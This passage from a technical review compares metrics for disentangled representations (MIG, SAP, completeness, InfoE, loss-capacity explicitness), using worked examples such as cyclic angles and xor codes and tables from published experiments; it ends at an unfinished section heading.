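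These differences affect models' rankings as well as their scores. Across Hsu and colleagues' trained models, InfoC and completeness had a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the matching pair of modularity scores. Two older models ranked above Hsu and colleagues' own model on InfoC but below it on completeness.

### MIG as an overall score

Chen and colleagues presented MIG as a measure of disentanglement in general. They gave two reasons for subtracting the second-highest mutual information. First, if the latents are rotated relative to the factors, several latents each carry a fair amount of information about the same factor, and the subtraction lowers the score. Second, if one latent reliably captures a factor, no other latent needs to carry it, which they describe as compactness.

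The gap detects rotation, since the mixed code (a + b, a − b) has a MIG of 0, but it misses packing, where one latent holds several factors. If a code's first latent is 2a + b and its second is constant, both columns of its matrix are (1, 0). MIG is then 1, its maximum, even though the first latent holds both factors and modularity is 0. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SAP has the same limitation. They expected it to matter mainly when the factors are correlated, but a and b are independent here.

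*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a code with 1,000 latents, where 500 are copies of one binary factor and 500 are copies of another. Each latent encodes only one factor, yet MIG and SAP are both 0, which the paper calls contrary to intuition. But 0 is about right for a compactness score, and is strange only if MIG is supposed to measure disentanglement as a whole.

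Many researchers have used MIG to measure disentanglement as a whole. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) treats one latent per factor as the ideal behind most disentanglement metrics, and MIG as the concise statement of that ideal. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) compares models by average MIG and suggests that an extra training term would improve "the overall disentanglement". Hsu and colleagues blame the ambiguous name, and say that Chen and colleagues considered only compactness without mentioning the distinction. This criticism is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues gave compactness as one of their two reasons, although they did not separate it from modularity.

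Carbonneau and colleagues describe MIG-sup, a companion score to MIG that takes the gap along each row instead of each column. A low MIG can come from latents that mix factors or from harmless copies of pure latents. These call for different repairs, and a score like MIG-sup helps tell them apart.

### Copies, coordinates, composites and overflow

A factor can spread over several latents for quite different reasons.

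In the simplest case the latents are copies, as in the code (θ, θ) for an angle θ. Deleting the second latent loses no information.

The code (cos θ, sin θ) also uses two latents for one angle, but both are necessary. An angle and its mirror image, such as 30° and 330°, have the same cosine, so only the sine separates them. The latents are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

Composite factors are properties with several parts. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a light source, which has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. Speaker identity is a harder example because nobody can list all its parts. A model could number the speakers and store the number in one latent, which would be perfectly compact. But the numbering would be arbitrary, so speakers with similar voices might have numbers that are far apart.

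A factor can also have more values than one latent can represent. Hsu and colleagues' quantised-latent autoencoder, QLAE, restricts each latent to ten values, but some factors in their datasets have up to 40. The model encoded such factors in several latents. Ten values can carry at most 3.32 bits, and 40 equally likely values need 5.32, so a modular code that captures the factor fully has to put at least 2 bits in other latents. If one other latent holds them, the highest possible MIG for that factor is (3.32 − 2) / 5.32, or 0.25. A model that left those 2 bits out could score 0.62.

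Scores that evaluate one latent at a time can also fail to detect the spread. Suppose one latent holds a random number from 0 to 7, and another holds that number plus the factor, starting again from 0 after 7. Neither latent alone carries any information about the factor, but the two together determine it. *Who Guards the Guardians?* calls codes like this "distributed". Its example is a circuit whose voltage is √(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ and a₂ are latents and neither alone is enough to predict the voltage.

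The table compares four of these cases for a factor with eight equally likely values, or 3 bits. For the cosine and sine, the values are eight evenly spaced angles starting at 22.5°. For overflow, the first latent can hold only four values and the second holds the remainder.

| | Bits in first latent | Bits in second latent | Bits in both together | Bits the second adds to the first | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
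| Copies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine and sine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Overflow | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hidden by a random number | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

MIG is 0 for three of the four rows. The number of bits that the second latent adds is more useful, because it is 0 only for copies. Tokui and Sato's bounds on redundant information, described in the previous section, also separate the first two rows, because all 3 bits are redundant for the copies and at most 2 are redundant for the cosine and sine.

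Hidden spread can also occur when a factor has its own latent. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) considers the case where such a factor also equals the exclusive-or of two other latents. An example is the code (a, r, a xor r), where r is an unrelated bit. The column for a is (1, 0, 0), so a gets a perfect score on MIG, InfoC and any matrix-based version of completeness, even though the last two latents together also fully encode a.

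### A controlled test of duplicates and angles

Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on codes that represent each factor with several latents, either as copies or as coordinates. They built the codes from formulas instead of training a model, so they knew the correct answer in advance. Each of the three codes had eight latents. The first represented four angles, each by its cosine and sine. The second held two copies of each of four factors, and the third held four copies of each of two factors. All three codes are perfectly modular but not compact.

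| | MIG | SAP | Completeness (random forest) | Completeness (lasso) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Cosine and sine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

MIG gives all three codes the same score, because the top two entries in each column are about equal.

Completeness computed with a random forest comes closest to counting latents. For a factor spread evenly over k of eight latents, the score is 1 − log k / log 8, which is 0.67 for two latents and 0.33 for four. But a factor encoded as two identical copies gets the same score as one encoded as a cosine and a sine, so the score doesn't distinguish a redundant second latent from a necessary one.

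The lasso gives the wrong completeness score for every code, for two reasons. When there are copies, it puts all its weight on one. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on large weights, but the penalty is the same whether one copy has all the weight or several share it, so the result must also depend on the fitting procedure. For the angles, a linear fit can make some use of the sine but none of the cosine, which has zero correlation with an angle between 0° and 360°. The lasso therefore gives the cosine no weight, and the factor appears to be in one latent.

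The SAP score of 0.6 has the same cause. A linear fit on the sine explains 61% of the angle's variance and one on the cosine explains none, so the gap is 0.61. This gap depends on where the angle is measured from. If the evaluator moved the zero point by 45°, each latent would explain 30% of the variance and SAP would be 0 for the same code.

Julka and colleagues score a column differently. They divide each entry by the information that all the latents carry together, then subtract the root mean square of the other entries from the largest entry. In a code with eight latents, their formula gives 0.62 to two copies and 0.41 to the cosine and sine of the eight-valued angle. It distinguishes the two codes but rates the redundant one as more compact.

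They also criticise completeness for scoring some codes too highly. In their tests it gave 0.75 and 0.68 to two codes they had designed to be modular but not compact, though it was close to 0 for two that were neither. Averaging over factors explains at least part of this. If one factor splits evenly over two of three latents and another has the third latent to itself, their scores are 0.37 and 1, which average 0.68. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each factor's score separately, which would avoid this problem.

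### The case against requiring compactness

Ridgeway and Mozer accept modularity and explicitness as defining features of a disentangled code, but reject compactness. Their main example is an object's orientation.

1. Some factors are cyclic. An orientation of 359° is almost the same as one of 1°.
2. A good code gives similar orientations similar values, so the code should vary continuously with the orientation.
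3. It also gives different orientations different values, since otherwise it loses information.
4. No map from a circle to a line is both continuous and one-to-one.

It follows that no single latent can be a good code for orientation, while the pair (cos θ, sin θ) can.

Any latent z(θ) that varies continuously around the circle must have the same value at some pair of opposite orientations. To prove this, let d(θ) = z(θ) − z(θ + 180°). After half a turn, d has the same size but the opposite sign, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

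The premise most open to dispute is continuity. A latent that stores the angle as a number from 0° to 360° carries all the information and is perfectly compact, but it jumps at 360°. This doesn't matter for a lookup table, but an encoder network computes a continuous function of the pixels, so it cannot jump. At best, its output falls from 360° back to 0° over a narrow range of orientations, and images in that range get badly wrong values. A dataset with coarse steps, such as 40 orientations, may contain no images in that range, so a benchmark could miss the problem.

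Eastwood and Williams make the narrower claim that a single latent cannot accurately capture a cyclic factor if the model is trained using an assumed latent distribution that does not wrap around, such as the usual bell curve. A model whose latents did wrap around could in principle capture the factor with just one.

Their teapot experiment provides some evidence. Azimuth, or horizontal viewing angle, covered the full circle, while elevation covered only a quarter circle. The table shows completeness for each factor, measured with a random forest. PCA (principal component analysis) is a classical linear method, and InfoGAN is a network that learns to generate images from which the input code can be recovered.

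| | Azimuth | Elevation | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| β-VAE | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| InfoGAN | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Azimuth was the least compact factor in all four models. InfoGAN is the clearest case, because its other four factors were nearly compact. Its azimuth score of 0.59 is equivalent to an even spread over about 2.6 latents. Two of the latents it used resembled a sine and a cosine of the azimuth, as expected for a cyclic factor. A third resembled a step function, which was unexpected because a sine and a cosine already determine the angle. The other models are weaker evidence, because they also spread elevation across multiple latents, even though it is not cyclic.

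Ridgeway and Mozer also object that forcing a network to find a minimal code leaves it few acceptable solutions, so it may get stuck in a poor one, while redundancy allows many equivalent solutions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The objection applies to enforcing compactness during training and does not show that a finished code is better when each factor is spread over several latents. A developer could train a model with spare latents and delete the copies afterwards. However, spare latents can still be useful after training if they make it possible to answer more questions about a factor with a linear rule.

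Carbonneau and colleagues emphasise that many factors are not one-dimensional. They argue that compactness is only worth measuring if the evaluator can break every factor into one-dimensional parts, which is often impossible. Even when it is possible, the result depends on which factors the evaluator lists. A code with separate latents for red, green and blue is compact if the three colour channels are listed as separate factors, but not if colour is listed as one factor. This choice can have the opposite effect on modularity, as it does for the red-plus-green latent in the previous section.

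A factor cannot always be split into independent one-dimensional factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) point out that rotations of an object in three dimensions do not split into independent rotations about three axes, because turning the object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. They conclude that a disentangled code should keep all such rotations together in one multi-dimensional part.

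Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A code is disentangled if it splits into subspaces and each kind of transformation affects only its own subspace. They call compactness "definitely a point of disagreement" in the field, and their definition lets each subspace have any number of dimensions. This is a choice of definition, not an experimental finding, but it is principled because the structure of the transformations determines how many dimensions a subspace needs.

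Higgins and colleagues use a small grid world to show how a code with one latent per factor can lose structure. An object that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite one, and colour also runs in a cycle. A variational autoencoder trained on images of this world learned roughly one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. The code was compact, but it lost the cycles. A step to the right added a fixed amount to one latent everywhere except at the edge, where the latent had to jump back. Higgins and colleagues also wrote a code by hand that uses two latents for each cyclic factor, so that a step to the right is the same small rotation of two latents everywhere, including at the edge.

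### What a compact code makes easier

Ridgeway and Mozer concede that compactness makes a code easier to interpret. To learn how a compact code represents size, a person only has to look at one latent. If the code spreads size over five latents, the person has to find all five and work out how they combine.

Editing is harder too. Kumar and colleagues warn that when two latents both follow a factor, changing only one may produce unrealistic images. If both latents are copies of an angle, the change gives a combination such as (10°, 200°), which never occurred in the decoder's training. If they are its cosine and sine, the change usually moves the point off the circle, to a position that corresponds to no angle. The editor has to change both latents together, which is easy with the rule that relates them but can't be done reliably without it.

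Kumar and colleagues compared a β-VAE with their own model, DIP-VAE-I, on images of simple shapes. DIP-VAE-I scored slightly higher on the earlier metric that Ridgeway and Mozer class as a measure of modularity (98.7 against 95.7), but much lower on SAP (0.19 against 0.55). When Kumar and colleagues changed one latent at a time, the β-VAE seemed better disentangled, although its images were much blurrier. They explain that DIP-VAE-I split factors across several latents because it had many more latents than the data had factors and could not leave any inactive. Changing one latent at a time favours compact codes by design, but it is also how many people inspect and edit a model.

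Someone who wants a prediction to ignore a speaker's identity might delete the latent that carries it, but the prediction could still use any copy elsewhere. In the code (a, r, a xor r), for example, the last two latents still fully determine a after the first is deleted, and no column of the relation matrix shows this.

Kumar and colleagues suggest a compromise for factors spread over several latents: group the latents that correlate with one another, then compute SAP on the groups. This works when the latents are copies of one another, but it fails for the cosine and sine of an evenly distributed angle, which have zero correlation even though they describe the same angle. Grouping latents by the factor they carry would handle both cases. But every factor in a modular code would then have exactly one group, so the score could fall only when one factor's group also carried information about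 another factor, which is a failure of modularity.

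## Explicitness, or factors that a simple rule can read

Modularity and compactness concern where a code stores each factor, while explicitness concerns whether a simple rule can recover the factor's value. Ridgeway and Mozer count a code as failing explicitness if the information is missing, or if it is all there but takes a lot of computation to extract. In the first case, for example, noise might blur the latents so much that medium and large objects get the same values, and then no rule can tell them apart.

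The code (a xor b, b) fails in the second way. Its four possible values are the corners of a square. The two corners where a is 0 lie diagonally opposite each other, and so do the two where a is 1, so no straight line separates them. Checking whether the two latents differ still recovers a exactly. The second latent is b itself. The code therefore holds one full bit about each factor, but only b is explicit.

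Mutual information cannot capture this difference, because it puts no limit on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Processing data also never increases its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality), so by this measure an encoder's code is never better than the raw pixels. People train encoders anyway because the code is easier to use.

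A measure of explicitness has to limit the rule used to read factors from a code. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if a probe can be any function, two codes connected by a one-to-one map are equally useful. For example, (a xor b, b) would be as useful as (a, b).

### Which rules count as simple

Ridgeway and Mozer describe an ordering of rules by simplicity that they think the field already uses implicitly. The simplest rule is a threshold on one latent. A linear rule is the next simplest, and applies a threshold to a weighted sum of all the latents. Conjunctions come after that, and are satisfied only if several linear rules are all satisfied.

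Suppose one latent stores small, medium and large objects as 0, 1 and 2. A single threshold picks out the large objects, but picking out the medium ones takes two conditions, above 0.5 and below 1.5. If a code instead uses two latents to put the three sizes at the corners of a triangle, one linear rule can separate any size from the other two. Ridgeway and Mozer suggest that one could therefore call the less compact kind of code more explicit. They add that the difference disappears if the reader is a Gaussian classifier, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each size and picks the most likely one.

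They settle on linear rules because, in deep learning, a code often goes into another neural network. Each unit of that network computes a dot product, which is a weighted sum of its inputs. One unit can therefore read a linearly separable factor, while a conjunction takes more units.

This argument works well for codes that feed into networks but is weaker for codes that people read, because a rule like "medium objects lie between 0.5 and 1.5" is easier to understand than a weighted sum of ten latents.

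### Averaging the AUC

For each value of each factor, Ridgeway and Mozer train a logistic regression to tell images with that value from all others. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the latents into a probability. They score each classifier by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that it gives a random image with the value a higher probability than a random image without it. Explicitness is the average of these AUCs. They also tried radial basis function networks, which allow curved boundaries, but found logistic regression more robust.

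A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, so the scale effectively starts there. Doubling the AUC and subtracting 1 moves the start to 0, and turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.8. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) normalises the average AUC to run from 0 to 1, but the original definition does not, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

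The averaging can also hide a failure to encode factors with few values. On photographs of toys, Ridgeway and Mozer averaged over 50 toy types, two camera elevations and two viewing directions, so toy type accounted for 50 of the 54 terms. A code that identified the toy perfectly but carried no information about the viewpoint would score (50 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 54, or 0.96. Averaging within each factor first would give 0.67, which rescales to 0.33.

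### InfoE and information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues build the limit on computation into the definition of information itself. Let V be the set of rules that the reader may use. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible values of a factor f, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. Write H_V(f) for the lowest loss that any rule in V can reach without the code z, and H_V(f | z) for the lowest loss with it. The predictive V-information is

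I_V(z → f) = H_V(f) − H_V(f | z).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information, as decryption does for someone who can only read plain text. V must also include the option of ignoring the code, so that usable information is never negative.

For InfoE, Hsu and colleagues use linear models as V. They divide the V-information by H_V(f) so that the score runs from 0 to 1, then average over factors.

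For a numerical factor, this reduces to the familiar R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The model predicts a bell curve with mean ŷ and a fixed variance of ½, for which −log p is (f − ŷ)² plus a constant. Without the code, the best ŷ is the factor's average, so the loss is the factor's variance. With the code, the loss is the variance that remains after the regression. The drop divided by the original variance is R². (The constant cancels in the subtraction but not in the denominator, so the result is exactly R² only if the evaluator leaves the constant out.)

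InfoE can fall because information about a factor is missing or because a linear probe cannot recover it, and the score alone does not show which. The code (a xor b, b) contains all the information about a and b, but a linear probe has an R² of 0 for a and 1 for b, so InfoE is 0.5. Now suppose a latent is a Gaussian factor plus independent Gaussian noise with a quarter of the factor's variance. R² is then 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, and this loss is entirely due to missing information, since the best predictor is linear and no other probe can do better.

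It does work as a check on coverage, because it is sensitive to missing information. In the simulations of *Who Guards the Guardians?*, when codes copied some independent factors and dropped the rest, R² roughly matched the share of factors kept. The paper also gives the example of a circuit where voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that stores current and resistance determines the voltage. When simulated factors depended on two others in this way, the metrics penalised codes that left out the dependent factor. The paper calls this a false negative, because the code has lost no information. The penalty is still fair as a measure of explicitness, since a linear rule cannot multiply two latents.

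Different linear tests can disagree about how explicit a code is. For example, the eight evenly spaced orientations from the previous section could be encoded by storing each angle in a single latent or by storing its cosine and sine. The table gives the scores that follow from the definitions for both codes, with orientation treated first as eight categories and then as a number.

| | Mean AUC, rescaled | InfoE, categories | InfoE, number |
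|---|---|---|---|
| Angle in one latent | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine and sine | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The AUC is low for the single latent because a weighted sum of one latent can only rise or fall with it, so it can't rank a middle orientation above its neighbours on both sides. On the circle, a straight line can separate any one of the eight points from the rest. The InfoE for categories is 1 in both rows because multiclass logistic regression gives each value its own weighted sum and picks the largest, which can separate any distinct points on a line. It would still be 1 if the latent stored the orientations in scrambled order. The last column falls to 0.65 because, as in the test of SAP, the cosine doesn't improve the linear regression.

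The code that Ridgeway and Mozer recommend for orientation passes their explicitness test but fails when a linear regression has to predict the angle from it. A report of "linear explicitness" therefore needs to include how the evaluator recorded the factor.

Hsu and colleagues fit and score the linear models on the same images, with no penalty on large weights. This inflates R², because even random latents explain some of the variance by chance. On average, that fraction is about the number of latents divided by the number of images. They used 10,000 images and at most 18 latents, so the effect would be under 0.002. With 500 latents and 1,000 images, random latents would reach an R² of about 0.5. *Who Guards the Guardians?* scored R² on held-out samples instead and found it near 0 for random codes of every size tested. It recommends reporting a random code's score alongside the real code's.

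### The area under the loss-capacity curve

Eastwood and colleagues separate how easy a code is to use from how much information it contains by training probes of increasing capacity on the same code. Capacity might be the maximum depth of a probe's decision trees or the number of parameters in a neural network. Plotting each probe's loss on held-out images against its capacity gives the loss-capacity curve. Informativeness depends on the lowest point of the curve, and explicitness depends on how quickly the loss falls to that point as capacity increases.

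To score one factor, they draw a horizontal line at the code's lowest loss and measure the area A between the curve and this line. Explicitness is

E = 1 − A / (½ (κ_T − κ_1)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)),

where κ_1 and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the loss of a guess that ignores the code, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, often 0. The denominator is the area of a triangle, which is what A would be if the loss fell in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ*.

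In an invented example, five probes have capacities from 1 to 5, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. The triangle's area is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2. The five probes' losses are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area between two neighbouring probes is the average of their losses, so A is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70, and E is 1 − 0.70 / 2 = 0.65. The table compares this code with five others, taking informativeness as 1 minus the lowest loss.

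| Code | Losses at capacities 1 to 5 | A | E | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear copy | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick improvement | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Steady improvement | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Late improvement | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 3.10 | −0.55 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

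An E of 1 means the weakest probe does as well as any other. An E of 0 means the loss falls steadily as capacity grows, and a negative E means most of the improvement comes late, as it would for an encrypted message. These interpretations of zero and negative values assume that the code eventually reaches the best possible loss. If the loss instead fell in a straight line from 1 to only 0.5, E would be 0.5.

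The last row shows why E is meaningless alone. A constant code contains no information about the factors, but it gets a perfect score because no probe improves on the weakest one. E can even rank a better code lower. A code with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 does at least as well as the noisy copy with every probe, but its E is lower, at 0.8, because the stronger probes improve on the weakest one. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on photographs of a robot arm, with neural-network probes, a noisy copy of the factors had an E of 0.99 and an informativeness of 0.89, while the raw pixels had an E of 0.82 and an informativeness of 0.99.

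The score also depends on whether the evaluator plots capacity on a logarithmic or a linear scale. If the five probes in the worked example are trees with depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, E is 0.65 on a logarithmic scale and 0.86 on a linear one. Eastwood and colleagues tried both scales and found that the ranking of codes stayed essentially the same, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. They acknowledge that how to measure a neural network's capacity is an open research problem. They also cite Whitney and colleagues (2020), who plot loss against the number of training examples instead of capacity. This shows how much data a probe needs, which matters more when labels are scarce.

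### The same codes under different probes

Eastwood and Williams measured how well two kinds of probe, a linear lasso and a random forest that can fit curved relations, could predict the factors behind their teapot images. A probe that always guessed the average would get an error of 1.

| | Error with lasso | Error with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.09 |
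| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN ranks first with the lasso but third with the random forest. Switching from the lasso to the random forest cuts its error by less than half, but cuts the variational autoencoder's by three quarters. The autoencoder's code contains more information about the factors, but a linear rule can't use much of it.

Some of this comes from azimuth, the viewing angle that covers a full circle. With the lasso, the error for azimuth was 0.61 for the variational autoencoder and 0.48 for InfoGAN, and with the random forest it was 0.14 and 0.25. But the contrast is even larger for elevation, which isn't cyclic. Switching from the lasso to the random forest reduced the autoencoder's error from 0.60 to 0.09, and InfoGAN's only from 0.13 to 0.07.

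InfoGAN's error of 0.48 for azimuth is lower than the 0.63 that the best linear rule can reach from a sine and cosine alone. The third latent it used for azimuth, which resembled a step function, may explain the difference, because a latent that switches from low to high halfway round the circle can give an error of 0.50 without the other two. If that is the explanation, the third latent made the angle more explicit even though it adds no information once the sine and cosine are known.

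A random forest can do worse than a linear probe because it approximates a sloping line with many small steps. In Eastwood and colleagues' tests, an exact linear mixture of the factors, which a linear rule can read easily, had an E of only 0.72 with random forests. The type of probe can reverse a ranking even when each type covers a range of capacities. The table gives E on the robot-arm photographs. The random Fourier features probe applies a linear rule to a large set of randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the code.

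| | Neural networks | Random Fourier features | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Raw pixels score as more explicit than either learned code on two of the three probes, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for learning a code. With random Fourier features, the pixels score far below both codes.

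Hsu and colleagues scored their models with both InfoE and informativeness measured with a random forest. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 but disagreed widely on some models. The β-TCVAE had the lowest InfoE of six autoencoders, 0.72, but the third-highest random forest score, 0.87. A plain autoencoder tied for second on InfoE but was second from last with the random forest.

More recent papers often report results from several probes. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives R² for both a linear regression and a small neural network. *LatentVerse* (2026) tests codes with probes of increasing capacity. On one validation dataset, accuracy rose from 0.11 with a linear probe to 0.44 with a five-layer network. On another, the linear probe was already perfect. On a third, every probe stayed near chance, and someone using only a linear probe could easily have mistaken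 the first dataset for this one.

### Do linear tests reward large codes?

Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the robot-arm photographs, which have seven factors. Size, S, is the number of factors divided by the number of latents.

| Latents | Informativeness | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
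| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Explicitness hardly changes between 5 and 10 latents, then rises steeply. The smallest code scores slightly above the 10-latent one despite being much less informative, because E doesn't penalise a code for information that no probe can find.

The curves for the larger codes start lower, meaning that a linear probe already does well on them. This isn't surprising, since a linear probe has one weight per latent, so it has fifty times as many weights with 500 latents as with 10. The measure of capacity leaves out these extra weights, because for neural-network probes Eastwood and colleagues count only the parameters beyond those of the linear probe. This probably helps explain the high scores for raw pixels.

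It would be wrong to dismiss the whole effect as an artefact, though. Overfitting is unlikely to explain it, because the probes had 295,000 training images and the losses come from held-out ones. And a larger code can be easier to use in a way that matters. Take the code (a xor b, b) again and add a third latent, z3, equal to the product of the first two. Then

a = z1 + z2 − 2·z3,

so a linear rule now recovers a exactly, and its R² rises from 0 to 1. The new latent adds no information, because anyone could compute it from the other two. But the encoder has done a multiplication that a later layer would otherwise have to do, and an explicitness score should give credit for that. The cost is that there is one more latent to inspect, and it depends on both factors.

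Results also depend on how much data the probe is trained on. Eastwood and colleagues found that the performance gap between small and large codes narrowed as they gave the probes more training images. *Who Guards the Guardians?* built codes with one curved copy of each factor and a growing number of extra latents that combined several factors nonlinearly. Held-out R² collapsed as the codes grew, even though the codes lost no information, possibly because the linear fit generalised badly from only 800 training samples.

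Eastwood and colleagues address this problem by reporting S next to E, so readers can see that the score of 0.93 took about 71 latents per factor. This shows the trade-off but doesn't correct for it, and S doesn't determine how much explicitness should increase to justify an extra latent. S also counts inactive latents, so deleting a constant latent improves it without making the code more useful. When the aim is to compare training methods, a simpler solution is to give every model the same number of latents. Eastwood and Williams did this, as did Hsu and colleagues.

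### Whether explicitness belongs in the definition

Ridgeway and Mozer require a disentangled code to be explicit as well as modular. Higgins and colleagues point out that explicitness requires both that the code capture all the factors and that a linear rule can decode them. They see general agreement on the first requirement but call the second "a point of contention", and their own definition doesn't include it. Most models aren't trained for linearity, but several metrics give lower scores to models without it.

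Eastwood and Williams preferred nonlinear probes because they wanted informativeness to measure how much a code captures. The error of a weak probe also depends on how well the model has separated the factors, so informativeness then overlaps with their disentanglement score. The overlap shrinks as the probe becomes more powerful and disappears for a probe of unlimited capacity. They also expected models to store cyclic factors nonlinearly across several latents, and a linear probe would underrate those models. Ridgeway and Mozer, by contrast, considered linear readability part of the goal. The 2022 extension of Eastwood and Williams's framework accommodates both aims by scoring informativeness and explicitness separately.

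One argument against requiring linearity is that the result depends on the scale the evaluator chooses. Suppose the object is a square whose width is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and one latent stores the width exactly. R² is 1 if the evaluator records size as width but 0.94 if the evaluator records it as area, although the code and the images are the same. Modularity and compactness, when defined through mutual information, don't change either. The drop in R² is small here but grows with more strongly curved scales. Many factors, such as brightness or the pitch of a voice, have several reasonable scales.

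"Linear" can describe how a code changes as well as how it is decoded. Higgins and colleagues define a class of linear disentangled representations, in which each change in the world multiplies the code by a fixed matrix. They argue that an agent could learn to predict the effects of its actions more efficiently from such a code. Their hand-written code for the grid world, with two latents for each cyclic factor, is linear in this sense because every step is a rotation, but a linear regression cannot fully recover the position as a number. If a single latent stores the position instead, a linear rule reads it perfectly, but no matrix describes a step.

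The case for including coverage in the definition is therefore much stronger than the case for including linearity, and a powerful nonlinear probe tests coverage better than a linear one. Ease of reading still matters in practice. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments, E correlated strongly with how well simple probes did on later tasks. But ease of reading depends on who or what will read the code, so it makes more sense to report it as a separate score, along with the probe, the size of the code and the scale of each factor, than to require it of every disentangled code.

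## Which combinations of the three criteria are possible

A code can meet or fail each of the three criteria, which gives eight combinations. Seven are possible, and small noise-free codes are enough to produce them. The table below is worked out from the definitions, not taken from a published source. A code counts as modular if each latent depends on at most one factor, compact if changing any one factor moves exactly one latent, and explicit if, for every value of every factor, a linear rule separates that value from the others without error. The factors a and b are independent bits, except in two rows where a takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

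| Modular | Compact | Explicit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | (a, b) |
| yes | no | yes | (a, a, b) |
| no | no | yes | (a + b, a − b) |
| no | yes | no | 2a + b |
| no | no | no | (a xor b, a) |
| yes | yes | no | (a, b) with four-valued a |
| yes | no | no | (a, a, b) with four-valued a |
| no | yes | yes | impossible |

The code (a, b) stores two bits in separate latents, and a threshold on each latent recovers its bit, so the code is modular, compact and explicit. Copying a into a third latent makes the code no longer compact, but it stays modular and explicit. In the code (a + b, a − b), changing either bit changes both latents, so the code is neither modular nor compact. It is still explicit, because a linear rule recovers both bits.

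The packed code 2a + b from the section on modularity is compact but not modular. A threshold at 1.5 recovers a, but no single threshold recovers b, because b takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 as the latent goes from 0 to 3.

In the code (a xor b, a), the first latent depends on both bits, so the code isn't modular. Changing a changes both latents, so it isn't compact. It isn't explicit either, because no linear rule can recover b from the two latents.

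The last two possible codes fail explicitness because a threshold can't separate a middle value of a, such as 1, from the values on both sides of it. A second copy of a doesn't help, since the four points still lie on a line.

These two rows depend on how strict the linear test is. Multiclass logistic regression, which uses a separate weighted sum for each value, recovers a perfectly from both codes. It can do the same for any noise-free modular code that keeps the values of each factor distinct. In such a code, the latents that carry a factor form one point p per value, so the classifier can pick the value whose point is nearest to the observed latents z. The squared distance is |z|² − 2p·z + |p|², and the first term is the same for every p, so weighted sums of the latents are enough to compare distances. By this test, a modular code can lack explicitness only if it is noisy or loses information,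 and only five combinations are possible for noise-free codes that keep all the information.

Published explicitness scores may not all use the same test. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each factor into ten bins and gave an explicitness score of 1.0 to a code with two copies of each factor. If a separate linear rule had to distinguish each bin from the rest, the average AUC could be at most 0.78, or 0.56 after rescaling, so their software probably compares the ten outputs with one another, as multiclass regression does.

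A constant code is hard to place in the table because it is modular but encodes no factor. Zhang and Sugiyama found that their modularity metrics all gave such a code 1.00, while DCI gave it 0.00 for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

### Why a compact and explicit code must be modular

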